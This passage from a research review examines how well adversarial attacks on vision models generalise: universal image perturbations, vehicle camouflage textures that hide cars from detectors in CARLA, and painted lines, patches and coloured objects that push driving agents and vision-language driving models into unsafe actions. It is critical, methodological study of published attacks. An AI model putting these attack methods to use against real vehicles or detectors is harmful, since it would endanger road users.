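Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of network. Wu and colleagues also fitted perturbations to 500 images for other classifiers, using the same method and nearly the same budget. The fooling rate was 77.4% on VGG-16 but only 40.9% on ResNet-50 and 34.6% on GoogLeNet. The GoogLeNet figure is close to what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got from 500 images in 2016. Comparing only the headline results, 32 images for VGG-16 and 500 for GoogLeNet, would overstate the newer method's advantage, which comes largely from VGG-16 being easier to fool.

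The perturbation budget also affects how many training images are needed. Wu and colleagues allowed a length of 4,000, twice the budget in the original study. This is close to 3,880, the greatest length possible when each value in a 224 by 224 colour image can change by at most 10. But a limit on length alone lets the search change some pixels by much more than 10. In the study by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, the noise budget doesn't count the warp. When they kept the noise limit at 10.2 and added the warp, 1,000 images gave a fooling rate above 95%, while noise alone needed 4,000 images to reach about 80%. A stronger perturbation can probably fool many images even if its direction is slightly off, so it needs fewer training images to find a good enough direction.

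The search method can matter more than the number of training images, as Khrulkov and Oseledets showed on VGG-19. They look only for directions that one layer amplifies, and Wu and colleagues build their patterns out of stripes. Both searches are much more restricted than one that can set every pixel freely, so they are less able to fit chance features of the training images. That would explain why they need so few images, although neither study tested this. Less restricted searches can also be improved, as the gradient-aggregation study and Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed with 500 images.

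Mopuri and Garg fitted perturbations without any photographs. They searched for a pattern that, when fed to the network on its own, produces the strongest possible responses in the network's layers. The perturbations fooled CaffeNet on 80.9% of validation photographs, GoogLeNet on 56.4% and VGG-19 on 43.6%. The GoogLeNet rate is higher than the 2016 method achieved with 500 images. Hayes and Danezis reran Mopuri and Garg's method and got a similar 41.1% on VGG-19.

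Mopuri and Garg did use 1,000 held-out photographs to decide which version of the perturbation to keep, but choosing among a few versions relies on data much less than fitting every pixel does. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) continues this work with substitute images derived from the perturbation itself. If a pattern can fool a network on half of all photographs without being fitted to any, part of its effect must come from the network alone, which supports the main conclusion of the 2023 comparison.

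The studies also measure success differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count any change of label, which *Universal Adversarial Training* criticises because it includes changes from a wrong label to the right one. Hayes and Danezis count all errors. Wu and colleagues count only images that the classifier got right before the perturbation.

The choice of measure can create or hide a generalisation gap. *Universal Adversarial Training* fitted a perturbation for the network Inception-V1 to 5,000 photographs. With the perturbation, the network correctly classified 17.2% of the fitting photographs and 19.8% of new ones, a gap of only 2.6 points. Without it, the network correctly classified 76.9% of the fitting photographs and 69.7% of the new ones. The perturbation therefore reduced accuracy by 59.7 points on the fitting photographs and 49.9 points on the new ones, a gap of almost ten points.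 Most of this larger gap arises because the fitting photographs came from the network's own training data, on which it is more accurate even without the perturbation.

### The number of images and their variety

In most of these experiments, larger image sets are also more varied. Going from 500 ImageNet photographs to 10,000 adds hundreds of new classes as well as more examples of each. The threshold at 1,000 images in *Universal Adversarial Training* could therefore exist because fitting a perturbation requires an example of nearly every class, or because the paper's search method needs about 1,000 images, whatever their classes.

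Other results suggest that covering every class is neither necessary nor sufficient. Wu and colleagues fitted a perturbation to 32 photographs from 32 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it fooled VGG-16 on more than half of the new photographs. Hayes and Danezis used five images from every CIFAR-10 class and got a gain of about 11 points. These studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of images fixed and vary the number of classes, for example by fitting one perturbation to 500 photographs from ten classes and another to 500 photographs from 500 classes. None of the studies in the table did this.

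Two studies changed the kind of image used for fitting. In one, Mopuri and Garg used the 2016 method to fit perturbations to pictures from Places-205, a collection sorted by type of place, and tested them on ImageNet classifiers. The fooling rate was 73.1% on CaffeNet and 28.2% on GoogLeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached 93.3% and 78.9% on the same networks by fitting to ImageNet photographs. On GoogLeNet, using Places-205 instead of ImageNet lowered the fooling rate by about 50 percentage points, roughly as much as cutting the number of ImageNet photographs from 10,000 to 500.

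The 2023 comparison found much less sensitivity. It fitted perturbations to 20,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and to 20,000 from ImageNet, and reports no significant difference between them on ImageNet classifiers. For fixed patterns, this holds for five of the six objectives, which are the quantities that the search is designed to increase. With those five, using COCO instead of ImageNet lowered the average fooling rate over three networks by at most 2.5 points. With the sixth, which is based on the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, the rate fell from 88.3% to 77.5%. The kind of image can therefore matter even when the number of images is large, but how much depends on the search.

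COCO and Places-205 are large and varied, so neither comparison shows what happens when all the images used for fitting look alike. The closest evidence is the experiment by Park and colleagues described earlier, in which altered copies of one image produced weaker perturbations than a set of different images.

### From photographs to driving frames

The photographs in these experiments are independent of one another, or close to it, unlike neighbouring frames of one drive. A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that n frames come from scenarios of m frames each, and that the perturbation's effects on any two frames of one scenario have a correlation of ρ. The frames then determine the average effect only as precisely as

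n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images would. Take a ten-minute log with 1,200 frames from twelve places, 100 frames from each. If ρ is 0.5, the log is worth about 24 independent images, and if ρ is 0.9, about 13. The formula describes how well a sample estimates an average, not how well a fitted perturbation will generalise, and both values of ρ are invented for the example. But the search does maximise an average over its frames, so the calculation gives a sense of scale.

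By the most favourable results in the table, 24 images would be plenty, but by the original curve they would be far too few. No single count, whether 32, 500 or 1,000, can therefore serve as a rule for driving. More independent images usually help, at least until the curve levels off, and the number needed depends on the network, the budget and the search method. These two findings should carry over to driving better than any specific count.

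The threshold at the number of classes has no obvious counterpart in driving, because a planner that outputs a path has no list of 1,000 labels to cover. Differences in road layout, traffic, weather and the position of the sun probably matter more to a planner, but none of these experiments deliberately varied them.

Except in the tests with COCO and Places-205, the held-out images came from the same collection as the fitting images, so they resembled the fitting images about as closely as those images resembled each other. This also made the tests easier. A comparable driving experiment would fit a perturbation on random streets of a city and test it on other random streets of the same city, which would be easier than testing it in another country.

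In these experiments, the pixel noise covers each photograph in the same position and at the same size, but a patch on the back of a truck grows, tilts and moves across the frame as the car approaches. A driving perturbation must therefore work across new views as well as new scenes, and may need more training images for that reason alone.

All the classifiers in the table are convolutional networks with designs from 2014 and 2015. The number of images needed differs so much between VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, both from 2014, that it could easily be different again for a current driving model.

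## Vehicle textures tested at simulated locations not used for fitting

Several teams have tried to hide cars from object detectors by repainting them in a simulator. They place a 3D model of a vehicle at various points in a simulated world, take pictures from all around it, and search for a texture that makes the detector miss the vehicle in as many pictures as possible. Researchers can then easily test the finished texture elsewhere by moving the model to another street.

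Four of these studies state how many places they used. *TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2025) hid an army truck from the detector YOLOv8. *DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted a pattern to a Toyota Camry in one CARLA town and tested it in four others. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested a texture on car models not used for fitting. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) added fog and darkness.

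The table gives average precision for the detector that each texture was meant to fool. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the real one by at least half. The random texture is an unoptimised control.

| Study and detector | Fitted at | Tested at | Ordinary paint | Random texture | Fitted texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitriu and colleagues, YOLOv8 | 18 places | 7 other places | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
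| Suryanto and colleagues (DTA), EfficientDet | 250 places in one town | 200 places in four other towns | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| The same, YOLOv4 | As above | As above | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Suryanto and colleagues (ACTIVE), YOLOv3 | 250 places in one town, five car models | 50 places, one of those models | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| | | 20 places, five other models | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Zhou and colleagues (RAUCA), YOLOv3 | 20 places in each of 16 weathers | 4 other places per weather, same weathers | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
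| | | 4 places in each of 16 new weathers | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The fitted texture beat the random one in every test, so some of the effect carries over to new locations. None of the four studies reports the score at the fitting locations, so it is unknown how much of the effect is lost. The random control matters because random colours alone lowered EfficientDet's score by 0.36, more than half of the 0.64 drop from the fitted texture.

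### A truck at 25 places

Dimitriu and colleagues chose 25 places in a single scene built with the game engine Unreal Engine 5. At each place they used 1,000 pictures of the truck, taken from random directions and from 5 to 35 metres away. They fitted the texture to the 18,000 pictures from 18 places and tested it on the 7,000 from the other seven. (One passage of the paper gives eight test positions.) This is the clearest split in the group because little besides the place changes. The truck and the range of viewpoints stay the same, and the pictures include neither night scenes nor varied weather.

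YOLOv8 found the truck in 74.5% of the test pictures when the truck had ordinary paint, and in just under 1%, or about 68 of 7,000, when it had the fitted texture. Even if all 68 came from one of the seven places, the detector would have found the truck in only 7% of the pictures there, so the texture must have worked at all seven.

Seven places are still a small sample of a simulated world. Suppose the texture fails at a share p of all the places where the truck could stand. The chance that seven places picked at random would all be successes is

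(1 − p)⁷,

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 35%. Seven successes alone therefore cannot rule out failure at a third of the places, whereas 200 successes out of 200 would bring that limit down to 1.5%. A failure rate of a third seems unlikely here, given how completely the texture worked at each of the seven. But the limit depends on the number of places, and taking more pictures at each one does not lower it.

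The test places were also not entirely new. To calculate how each change of colour affected the detector, Dimitriu and colleagues used a neural network that redraws the truck with a new texture and realistic light and shadow. They trained this network on pictures from all 25 places, including the seven test places, and held out only some of the textures. They also used it in the test to draw at least one of the rival textures. If it drew all of them, a texture that exploited a quirk of the network would have kept working at the new places because the same network drew it there.

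A smaller concern is that they compared several versions of their search on the test locations and then highlighted the best one, so these locations were not fully held out. The choice can't have mattered much, since the three alternatives in their main comparison scored between 0.02 and 0.04, against 0.01 for the highlighted version.

Changing the detector reduced the effect far more than changing the location did. On Faster R-CNN, which was not used for fitting, the same texture lowered average precision at the test locations from 0.84 to 0.32. The search method also affected the result. When Dimitriu and colleagues refitted the DTA pattern to their own truck and simulated world, YOLOv8 scored 0.29 with that pattern on the truck.

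The painted truck sometimes had the side effect of making YOLOv8 report objects elsewhere in the image, where there were none. Dimitriu and colleagues attribute this to detectors relying on the context around an object. If they are right, there is reason to expect results to vary with the surroundings.

### New towns and new cars

A new town is a harder test than new places in the same town, because both the road layout and the buildings change. Suryanto and colleagues fitted their pattern on 2,000 pictures from CARLA's Town03, with eight views of the car at each of 250 places, all from five metres away and at the same camera angle. They tested the pattern at 200 places in four other towns, from three distances and three camera angles.

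The pattern worked well against EfficientDet, but a separate version fitted to YOLOv4 worked much less well against that detector. The weak result has at least three possible explanations: the pattern may not carry over to new towns, it may not carry over to new viewpoints, or YOLOv4 may have resisted it even in Town03. A score from Town03 with the same range of viewpoints would have distinguished between these. The test locations were also chosen so that little blocked the view of the car, so the results don't cover a car half hidden behind a van.

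The pattern is a small coloured mosaic that repeats over the whole car and has fewer than a thousand adjustable values. Restricting the search this much should keep the generalisation gap small, but it may also explain why the pattern is fairly weak. The study tests neither idea directly.

To fit the later texture, Suryanto and colleagues again used 250 places on one map, but with five car models and 15,000 pictures. One test used an Audi from the fitting set at 50 random places. In describing the data, they don't say whether they kept these places separate from the 250, so it is unclear whether this was a held-out test. The other test used five new car models at 20 places, which they describe as different scenes from those used in fitting.

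Average precision fell by 71 points in the test with the Audi and by 63 points in the test with the new cars, so the texture was about eight points less effective when both the cars and the places changed. That is a small loss for two changes at once, although many of the 250 fitting places may have looked much like the 20 test places.

### Weather, light and the surface of the car

Zhou and colleagues varied the weather and lighting instead of the town. They combined four sun heights with four fog densities to get 16 weather conditions, from clear noon to thick fog in the dark. For each condition, they picked 20 random places for fitting and four others for testing, and photographed the car from 128 viewpoints at each place. This produced about 41,000 pictures for fitting.

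The number of different locations in those pictures is uncertain. If the researchers drew new locations for each weather condition, there could be as many as 320 fitting locations, and the same street could have been used for fitting in fog and testing in sunshine. If they used the same draw throughout, there were only 20 fitting locations and four test locations.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the texture in 16 new weathers, including rain and dust. It lowered YOLOv3's score from the clean baseline by 0.45 in the new weathers and by 0.40 in the weathers used for fitting. YOLOv3's score against the texture was higher in the new weathers (0.37, compared with 0.30), but these were milder, and the detector also found the unpainted car more easily in them. Zhou and colleagues credit the good result to the extreme conditions in their fitting set.

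They also refitted the texture with the weather fixed at the simulator's default. YOLOv3 scored 0.42 against this texture, compared with 0.30 against the one fitted to all 16 weathers. They describe the two fitting sets as otherwise identical. If that includes the number of pictures, this is close to the experiment missing from the photograph studies, which would increase the variety of the pictures while keeping their number fixed. However, the added variety here is in the weather, not the locations.

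With an older rendering method, which cannot show fog or low sun on the car's surface, adding the weather conditions raised YOLOv3's score slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, so the attack became weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the weather then changed only the background and made the car look pasted in. They report one figure for each combination and no spread, so the 0.04 difference could be chance. The larger drop from 0.42 to 0.30 is more convincing.

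*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, supports it. The paper compared three fitting sets on six detectors. One score for the detector YOLOX, printed as 0.901, does not match the average printed beside it and is probably a misprint. On the other five detectors, average precision was 0.20 after fitting in one weather condition, 0.14 after fitting in 16, and 0.07 after fitting on a third, improved set. The third set had about 33,000 pictures, fewer than the second, but it changed the sun heights, the viewpoints and the car's surface material together, so it is unclear which change helped.

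The two papers also show how much a result can depend on the test set. Both tested the published ACTIVE texture on the same make of car, against YOLOv3, in weathers that the RAUCA texture had not been fitted to. The car with the texture scored 0.59 in the first paper and 0.18 in the extended one, while the unpainted car scored 0.81 and then 0.59. The drop caused by the texture nearly doubled, from 0.22 to 0.42. A change of material may explain this. Zhou and colleagues replaced glossy car paint with something closer to a sticker in the improved fitting set, and if they did the same in the tests, there would have been less glare to hide the pattern.

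### Textures that fail once the simulator renders them

A texture can fail even on the street where it was fitted if the fitting pictures showed the car with the wrong lighting. Suryanto and colleagues checked this for four textures, including DAS and FCA, two earlier textures by other teams, on the same Audi in the same CARLA town. They measured YOLOv3's average precision on pictures from each method's fitting process, then on pictures in which the simulator rendered the whole painted car in the scene. The unpainted car scored 0.996.

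| Texture | Pictures from the fitting process | Full rendering in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| FCA | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| DTA | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| ACTIVE | 0.01 | 0.07 |

FCA lost 40 of its 48 points of effect. Both FCA and DAS use a separate program that draws the car and pastes it onto a picture of the town, without the reflections that the surroundings would cause. In the full rendering, reflections hid most of the pattern. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival texture, but the results of Zhou and colleagues are consistent with it. In their 16 fitting weathers, YOLOv3 scored 0.56 against FCA and 0.62 against random colours.

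A change in rendering method between fitting and testing can be mistaken for an effect of new locations. If a researcher fits a texture on pasted-in cars and it fails under full rendering on new streets, they may attribute the failure to the streets, even though the texture would have failed on the old ones too. If the same neural renderer produces both the fitting and the test images, the test can overstate how well the texture works at new locations, because it omits the loss that full rendering would cause. Rendering the finished texture in the simulator first at the fitting locations, then at new ones, would separate the effect of rendering from the effect of location.

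Some of the teams also wrapped their textures around scale models and photographed them, with varied results. With the DTA pattern on a 1:10 Tesla at ten indoor and outdoor places, EfficientDet scored 0.34, the same as in the simulator. Suryanto and colleagues photographed a similar model at five places, and YOLOv3's score fell from 0.91 to 0.09. Zhou and colleagues' final texture worked less well in print, where YOLOv3 scored 0.30 in photographs of a 1:12 Audi, compared with 0.01 in simulated new weather. Each test used a single model car per texture, so the results give only a rough idea of how well the textures would work on a full-size car.

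### Camouflage drawn afresh for each photograph

Partly because simulators offer a limited choice of vehicles and streets, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* uses real photographs. The study trained an image generator on 8,965 COCO photographs containing vehicles and tested it on 400 others. The generator repaints the vehicle to match either its immediate surroundings or something common in that type of scene, such as grass in the countryside. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 0.86 to between 0.15 and 0.17. On aerial pictures of a district in New Zealand, it fell from 0.98 to 0.18 or 0.28, depending on the version.

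These effects are large and span hundreds of new scenes, but they do not show that a single camouflage transfers between scenes, because the generator creates a new one for every photograph. The generator itself works on new scenes, but a car with one coat of paint cannot benefit from it in the same way.

The study's comparison with an existing method, NAP, is more informative about fixed perturbations. The study used NAP to fit a single natural-looking patch to all the training photographs, then applied it unchanged to the test photographs. The patch lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 0.86 to 0.75 on COCO and from 0.98 to 0.89 on the aerial pictures. The comparison with a full repaint is uneven because a patch covers only part of a vehicle and NAP also has to keep it looking natural. Still, fitting to thousands of varied images did not produce a strong fixed perturbation here.

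The study's supplement adds a cross-location test, which puts different backgrounds behind a few of the camouflaged vehicles. This is closer to scene transfer, but FCA failed in CARLA because of sunlight and reflections on the vehicle, which a new background does not by itself change.

### Many pictures, few places

The 14,400 pictures in the test with new car models come from 20 places, with 720 from each. Many views are necessary to show that a texture works from every side, but they add little information about other streets. If the effects on any two pictures from one place have a correlation of 0.5, again an invented value, the formula for correlated frames gives the 14,400 pictures as equivalent to about 40 independent ones, and the truck study's 7,000 test pictures as equivalent to about 14.

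Places in one town also resemble each other because they share buildings, trees, road surfaces and, under a fixed weather setting, the position of the sun. Two random points may even lie on the same street, and none of the four studies reports a minimum distance between fitting and test places. The DTA study avoids this problem by testing in other towns, although all five towns come from the same simulator.

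None of these studies varied the number of places used for fitting. Dimitriu and colleagues increased the number of pictures per place, but only because 200 were too few for their drawing network. There are therefore no curves for vehicle textures like those for photographs.

Comparing the studies with each other can't reliably produce such a curve, because they differ in the vehicle, the detector, the kind of texture and the way they rendered the test pictures. Each of these can shift the result by more than the number of places might, so the almost complete success with 18 places and partial success with 250 don't show that fewer places are better.

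The tests also differ from driving because all are open-loop and many use viewpoints that a car's camera would never have. Zhou and colleagues, for example, included views from 67.5 degrees above the horizontal. The effect at windscreen height may therefore be weaker or stronger than the average over all viewpoints.

Each study also uses only one split of its places into fitting and test sets, and reports one score per texture and detector. The truck study had already rendered 25 places, so it could have repeated the fit on a different set of 18 and shown how much the score on the remaining seven changes. That would have taken more computing time but no new pictures. A score of 0.01 might be typical of such splits, or the truck might still be detected at one or two test places in other splits.

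## Driving agents attacked in a few simulated scenarios

The texture studies counted missed cars in still pictures. In closed-loop studies, a model drives a simulated car past a painted road, a patch or a coloured object, and researchers record where the car goes. These tests are closer to real driving, but they are slow, so most cover only a few scenarios. Almost all also test each pattern in the same scenario it was fitted to.

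### Painted lines on three kinds of road

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator to attack two driving models that came with it. One had learned to imitate human drivers, and the other had learned by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). The main tests used a straight road, a left bend and a right bend, all of which the models normally handled with few infractions.

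Boloor and colleagues looked for harmful lines on both the "training map" and the "testing map", but they did not take lines fitted on one map and test them on the other. The names refer to the driving models, which learned to drive on the larger training map and took their driving tests on the smaller testing map. The researchers' first search tried the same grid of patterns in every scenario, so they could have counted how many patterns worked in more than one, but they give only separate totals for each scenario.

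A second search used earlier results to choose the next pattern. With the objective that worked best, which rewarded changes in steering, 95.2% of 600 runs on the right bend included a collision, compared with 7.5% on the straight road and none on the left bend. The car entered the opposite lane in 100% of runs on the right bend, 77.3% on the straight road and 99.8% on the left bend. Because each run tried a new pattern, these rates show how easily the search found harmful patterns, not how reliably one finished pattern works.

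Boloor and colleagues conclude that right turns are the easiest to attack and straight roads the hardest. That ranking depends partly on the objective used in the search. When the objective rewarded distance from the normal path instead, the car entered the opposite lane in 76.2% of runs on the straight road, compared with 35.4% on the left bend and 40.2% on the right bend.

They also looked at why one pattern of lines worked on the right bend. Without the lines, the model steered right (+0.58). With them, it steered slightly left (−0.18), and its strongest internal responses resembled those in an ordinary left bend. They suspect that the model responded to the lines as it would to a kerb. This is a single case, but if that is right, the pattern worked because it resembled a feature of a particular road layout, and it might do nothing on a road where a kerb in that position is no reason to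 turn.

The last experiment was an attempt to send the car down a different road at a single three-way junction without causing any infraction. The success rate varied a lot with the manoeuvre: 25.9% for changing a planned right turn into driving straight on, 1.4% for changing it into a left turn, and zero for changing straight driving into a left turn.

### Forty scenarios, fitted one at a time

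The 2019 search needed a new simulated drive for every candidate pattern. When Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) reran it for *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, it took 7 to 25 hours per scenario. Their own method pasted coloured rectangles into recorded drives and calculated directly how each change would affect the steering, which took at most 2.5 hours. That made it practical to cover 40 scenarios (16 straight, 12 left turns and 12 right turns), and they fitted a separate pattern to each.

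Yang and colleagues fitted the patterns on empty roads at noon in clear weather. For the main test, the model drove each scenario ten times among randomly placed cars and pedestrians. They added up its penalty points, with 2 for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or a fixed object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. The table gives average penalties for patterns of five rectangles.

| Scenarios | Weather in the test | 2020 method | 2019 search |
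|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | Clear noon, as in fitting | 6.65 | 4.73 |
| All 40 | Cloudy noon | 5.87 | 3.56 |
| All 40 | Rainy noon | 5.26 | 3.81 |
| All 40 | Clear sunset | 4.37 | 2.67 |
| 16 straight | Clear noon | 4.86 | 1.69 |
| 12 left | Clear noon | 6.65 | 5.60 |
| 12 right | Clear noon | 9.04 | 7.92 |

The patterns still caused infractions in traffic and weather not used to fit them, so they did not depend on one exact set of images. But each pattern was tested only on the stretch of road it was fitted to, so this is mostly transfer to new views, with traffic as the only new part of the scene.

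It is also unclear how much the attack worsens the model's driving. Yang and colleagues chose scenarios that the model completed without infractions on unmodified roads, but their tables compare the two search methods only with each other. A model that drives well on an empty road at noon may hit something in random traffic at sunset even with no pattern on the road.

Fitting the pattern to more than one recorded approach strengthened the attack, but the benefit levelled off after three. Five rectangles fitted to a single approach gave an average penalty of 4.17. Adding two approaches in which the car drifted slightly to either side raised it to 6.65, because the pattern then also worked after the car had begun to correct itself. Five or seven approaches gave about 6.3. All these approaches showed the same street, so the comparison doesn't establish how many streets a pattern would need to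 be fitted to.

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a fitted pattern still works after it is moved. They used a simple racing game seen from above and placed a grey pattern beside the track, fitted separately for a straight section, a left turn and a right turn. The patterns reduced the driving agent's total reward by about 18% on the straight and 32% on each turn. On the straight section, they then shifted the pattern without refitting it or changing the track. It worked as well or better closer to the track, but less well once part of it was out of view.

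### One junction in two renderings

In 2023, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, trained a neural radiance field on 1,800 images of one three-way junction in CARLA. A neural radiance field is a network that learns a scene from photographs and can draw it from new camera positions. In this reconstruction, they placed two small cars and three fire hydrants by the road and searched for colours that would push the driving model off course. They then put the same coloured objects into CARLA itself. The word "transferable" in the title refers to this step from the reconstruction to the simulator, but it could be misread as meaning transfer to unseen scenes.

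The model drove three routes through the junction, and the researchers ran the search from five random starting points (seeds) for each route. Cross-track error is the car's distance from the road centre, added up over the drive. The table gives means and standard deviations over the seeds. The control is the best of 50 random colourings.

| Route | No attack, CARLA | Fitted, reconstruction | Fitted, CARLA | Random, reconstruction | Random, CARLA |
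|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1448 | 4125 ± 124 | 2240 ± 574 | 1460 ± 8 | 1158 ± 163 |
| Right | 1315 | 4105 ± 847 | 2101 ± 75 | 2084 ± 10 | 1476 ± 12 |
| Straight | 1166 | 2347 ± 49 | 1702 ± 160 | 1132 ± 7 | 1193 ± 19 |

The fitted colours still increased the driving error in CARLA, but by much less than in the reconstruction. The increase over the drive without an attack was about 45% as large as in the reconstruction on the straight route, 28% on the right turn and 30% on the left. These percentages are approximate because the baseline comes only from CARLA.

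The test changed the rendering program but kept the same junction, routes, objects and driving model. It therefore measures transfer between two renderings of one scene. The attack lost more than half its effect even though the objects had not been moved to a different street.

Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues attribute the loss to visual flaws in the reconstruction, and another of their experiments partly supports this. When they fitted the colours against CARLA's own background images, the error on the left turn was 3397 ± 180, well above the 2240 they got after transfer, but on the other two routes it was no higher than after transfer. That experiment also used a different method to draw the objects, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

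On two of the three routes, the results also varied more between seeds in CARLA than in the reconstruction. The standard deviation across the five seeds rose from 124 to 574 on the left turn and from 49 to 160 on the straight route, but fell from 847 to 75 on the right turn. For the left turn in CARLA, a rough 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 1,530 to 2,950, and its lower end is close to the 1,448 of a drive without any attack. With a single seed, that attack could have looked either very strong or weak, which is a good reason to repeat a fit. The seeds changed only the starting colours, and different fitting scenes could add more variation.

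This study could hardly have tested new scenarios, because the researchers had trained its driving model only on this junction, using 180,000 images from the same three routes. Two thirds of the images came from CARLA and the rest from the reconstruction. At another junction, the model might have left the road even without an attack. When the researchers trained it further on drives past the coloured objects, the old patterns stopped working, and the errors fell to between 1,250 and 1,419. A new search, which could also move the objects, still found an effective attack on the right turn against a later version of the model.

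They repeated the experiment with a radio-controlled car on a square indoor track, placing the pattern at one corner. The error was 48 without an attack and 157 ± 1 with the attack in a reconstruction of the room. When a computer inserted the pattern into the real car's camera images, the error rose to 248 ± 72. When a monitor beside the track displayed the pattern, the error was 76 ± 48, and the spread between seeds was larger than the average effect. The car still left the track on some of these runs. Here too, the researchers tested the pattern in the same room and at the same corner they had fitted it to.

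### Agents that overrule their own model

Besides a neural network, a driving agent usually includes a controller, which turns the planned path into steering and throttle, and sometimes rules that check the plan against GPS. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used adversarial patches to attack three complete agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. Some patches were meant to stop the car and others to steer it off course.

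All the tests took place at two locations in one CARLA town, a straight road and a right turn. Wong and colleagues drove each agent through a location several times, fitted a patch to the recorded images, and tested it in the same scenario at the same location. They used five drives for the straight road and eight for the turn, where they saw more variation between drives.

The stopping patches worked on all three agents on the straight road. For TCP, three repeats gave the same result, and neither a patch of random noise nor one fitted without allowing for the simulator's colour changes stopped the car. The repeats show that the result is reproducible at that spot but provide little evidence about other spots. The test was also easier because the researchers had switched off the simulator's lighting on the patch. In the texture studies, reflections and sunlight had hidden much of the pattern.

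Steering was much harder to attack. On both TCP and NEAT, the patches changed the model's planned direction, but the car stayed on course because the rules or the controller overrode the model's output. With the rules switched off, the car left its lane under TCP but not under NEAT. An open-loop test of the planned direction would have counted all these attacks as successes.

Wong and colleagues also checked the Leaderboard's routes and found that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible at 30% or more of the locations in that town. Such figures on how locations differ are rare. A steering patch could therefore work on TCP at no more than 70% of those locations, however well it transferred between streets.

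### Patches against models that explain themselves

Some newer driving models combine vision with a language model to describe the scene in words and recommend an action, such as braking for a pedestrian. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested three of these models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026). They used two scenarios in one town of the CARLA simulator. In the first, the car approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk, with an adversarial patch on a bus shelter. In the second, it drove along a highway past a patch on a billboard, with a concrete barrier on its right.

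Each scenario had its own patch and unsafe target action, and the study reports no test of a patch in another scenario. An attack succeeded in a frame if the model recommended the target action. Over both scenarios, the models did so in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one, an increase of around 70 percentage points for every model.

The effect was highly significant in a statistical test that allowed for the similarity between frames from one approach, which many studies in this field neglect. But this result can only generalise to further approaches to the same bus shelter or billboard, because there was only one of each. The success rate also depended on which part of the approach the researchers counted. At the crosswalk, OmniDrive's success rate was 71.8% overall and between 82% and 91% at distances of 10 to 25 metres.

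In a companion paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) varied the model instead of the scene. They fitted patches to each of three models and tried them on the other two, with five runs per scenario. At the crosswalk, patches succeeded in 72% to 84% of cases on their own model and 58% to 72% on the others. The paper also describes a "universal" patch, meaning one fitted to all three models. The scenarios were again the crosswalk and the highway, with separate patches for each.

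The companion paper concludes that such patches can be expected to work reliably in several driving contexts. No one tested the bus-shelter patch on the billboard, so the results support only the narrower claim that, in both scenarios, a patch made for that scenario also worked on other models.

The two papers used the same models and the same two scenarios, so comparing their success rates gives a rough check on how repeatable such figures are. The table gives the rates in per cent. Those from the companion paper are for patches fitted to the model under test.

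| Model | Crosswalk, 2026 comparison | Crosswalk, companion paper | Highway, 2026 comparison | Highway, companion paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 73.9 |

Three of the six pairs differ by 8 to 13 points, although the 2026 comparison reports margins of only about 3 points. The patches may have differed. One passage of the 2026 comparison describes a search that queried Dolphins, so its results for the other two models could come from patches fitted to Dolphins. Whatever the reason, the reported margins understate how much the result can change when a team repeats the work.

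Both papers call their tests closed-loop, but they score the model's recommendations and do not report crashes. Given the Leaderboard results, a car might not always follow a bad recommendation.

### Why results vary more when the model drives

When the model drives, each error moves the car, and the next image shows the road from a slightly wrong position. A simple model shows why this matters. Let eₜ be the car's distance from its normal path after t steps, let b be the sideways push that the pattern adds at every step, and let a be the share of the existing error that remains after the driving model has reacted. Then

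eₜ₊₁ = a × eₜ + b.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the push is 10 centimetres per step. If a is 0.9, the model corrects a tenth of its error at each step, and the car is 88 centimetres off course after 20 steps and never more than a metre. If a is 1.1, each error makes the next one worse, and the car is 5.7 metres off course after 20 steps. The same push can therefore be harmless in one scenario and put the car into oncoming traffic in another.

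On the straight road in the 2019 study, the steering swung one way and then sharply back as the model recovered. Boloor and colleagues attribute the recovery to the model's training, which included drives from randomly shifted starting positions. A model without such training may have had no training images from the wrong lane, so what it does there is harder to predict.

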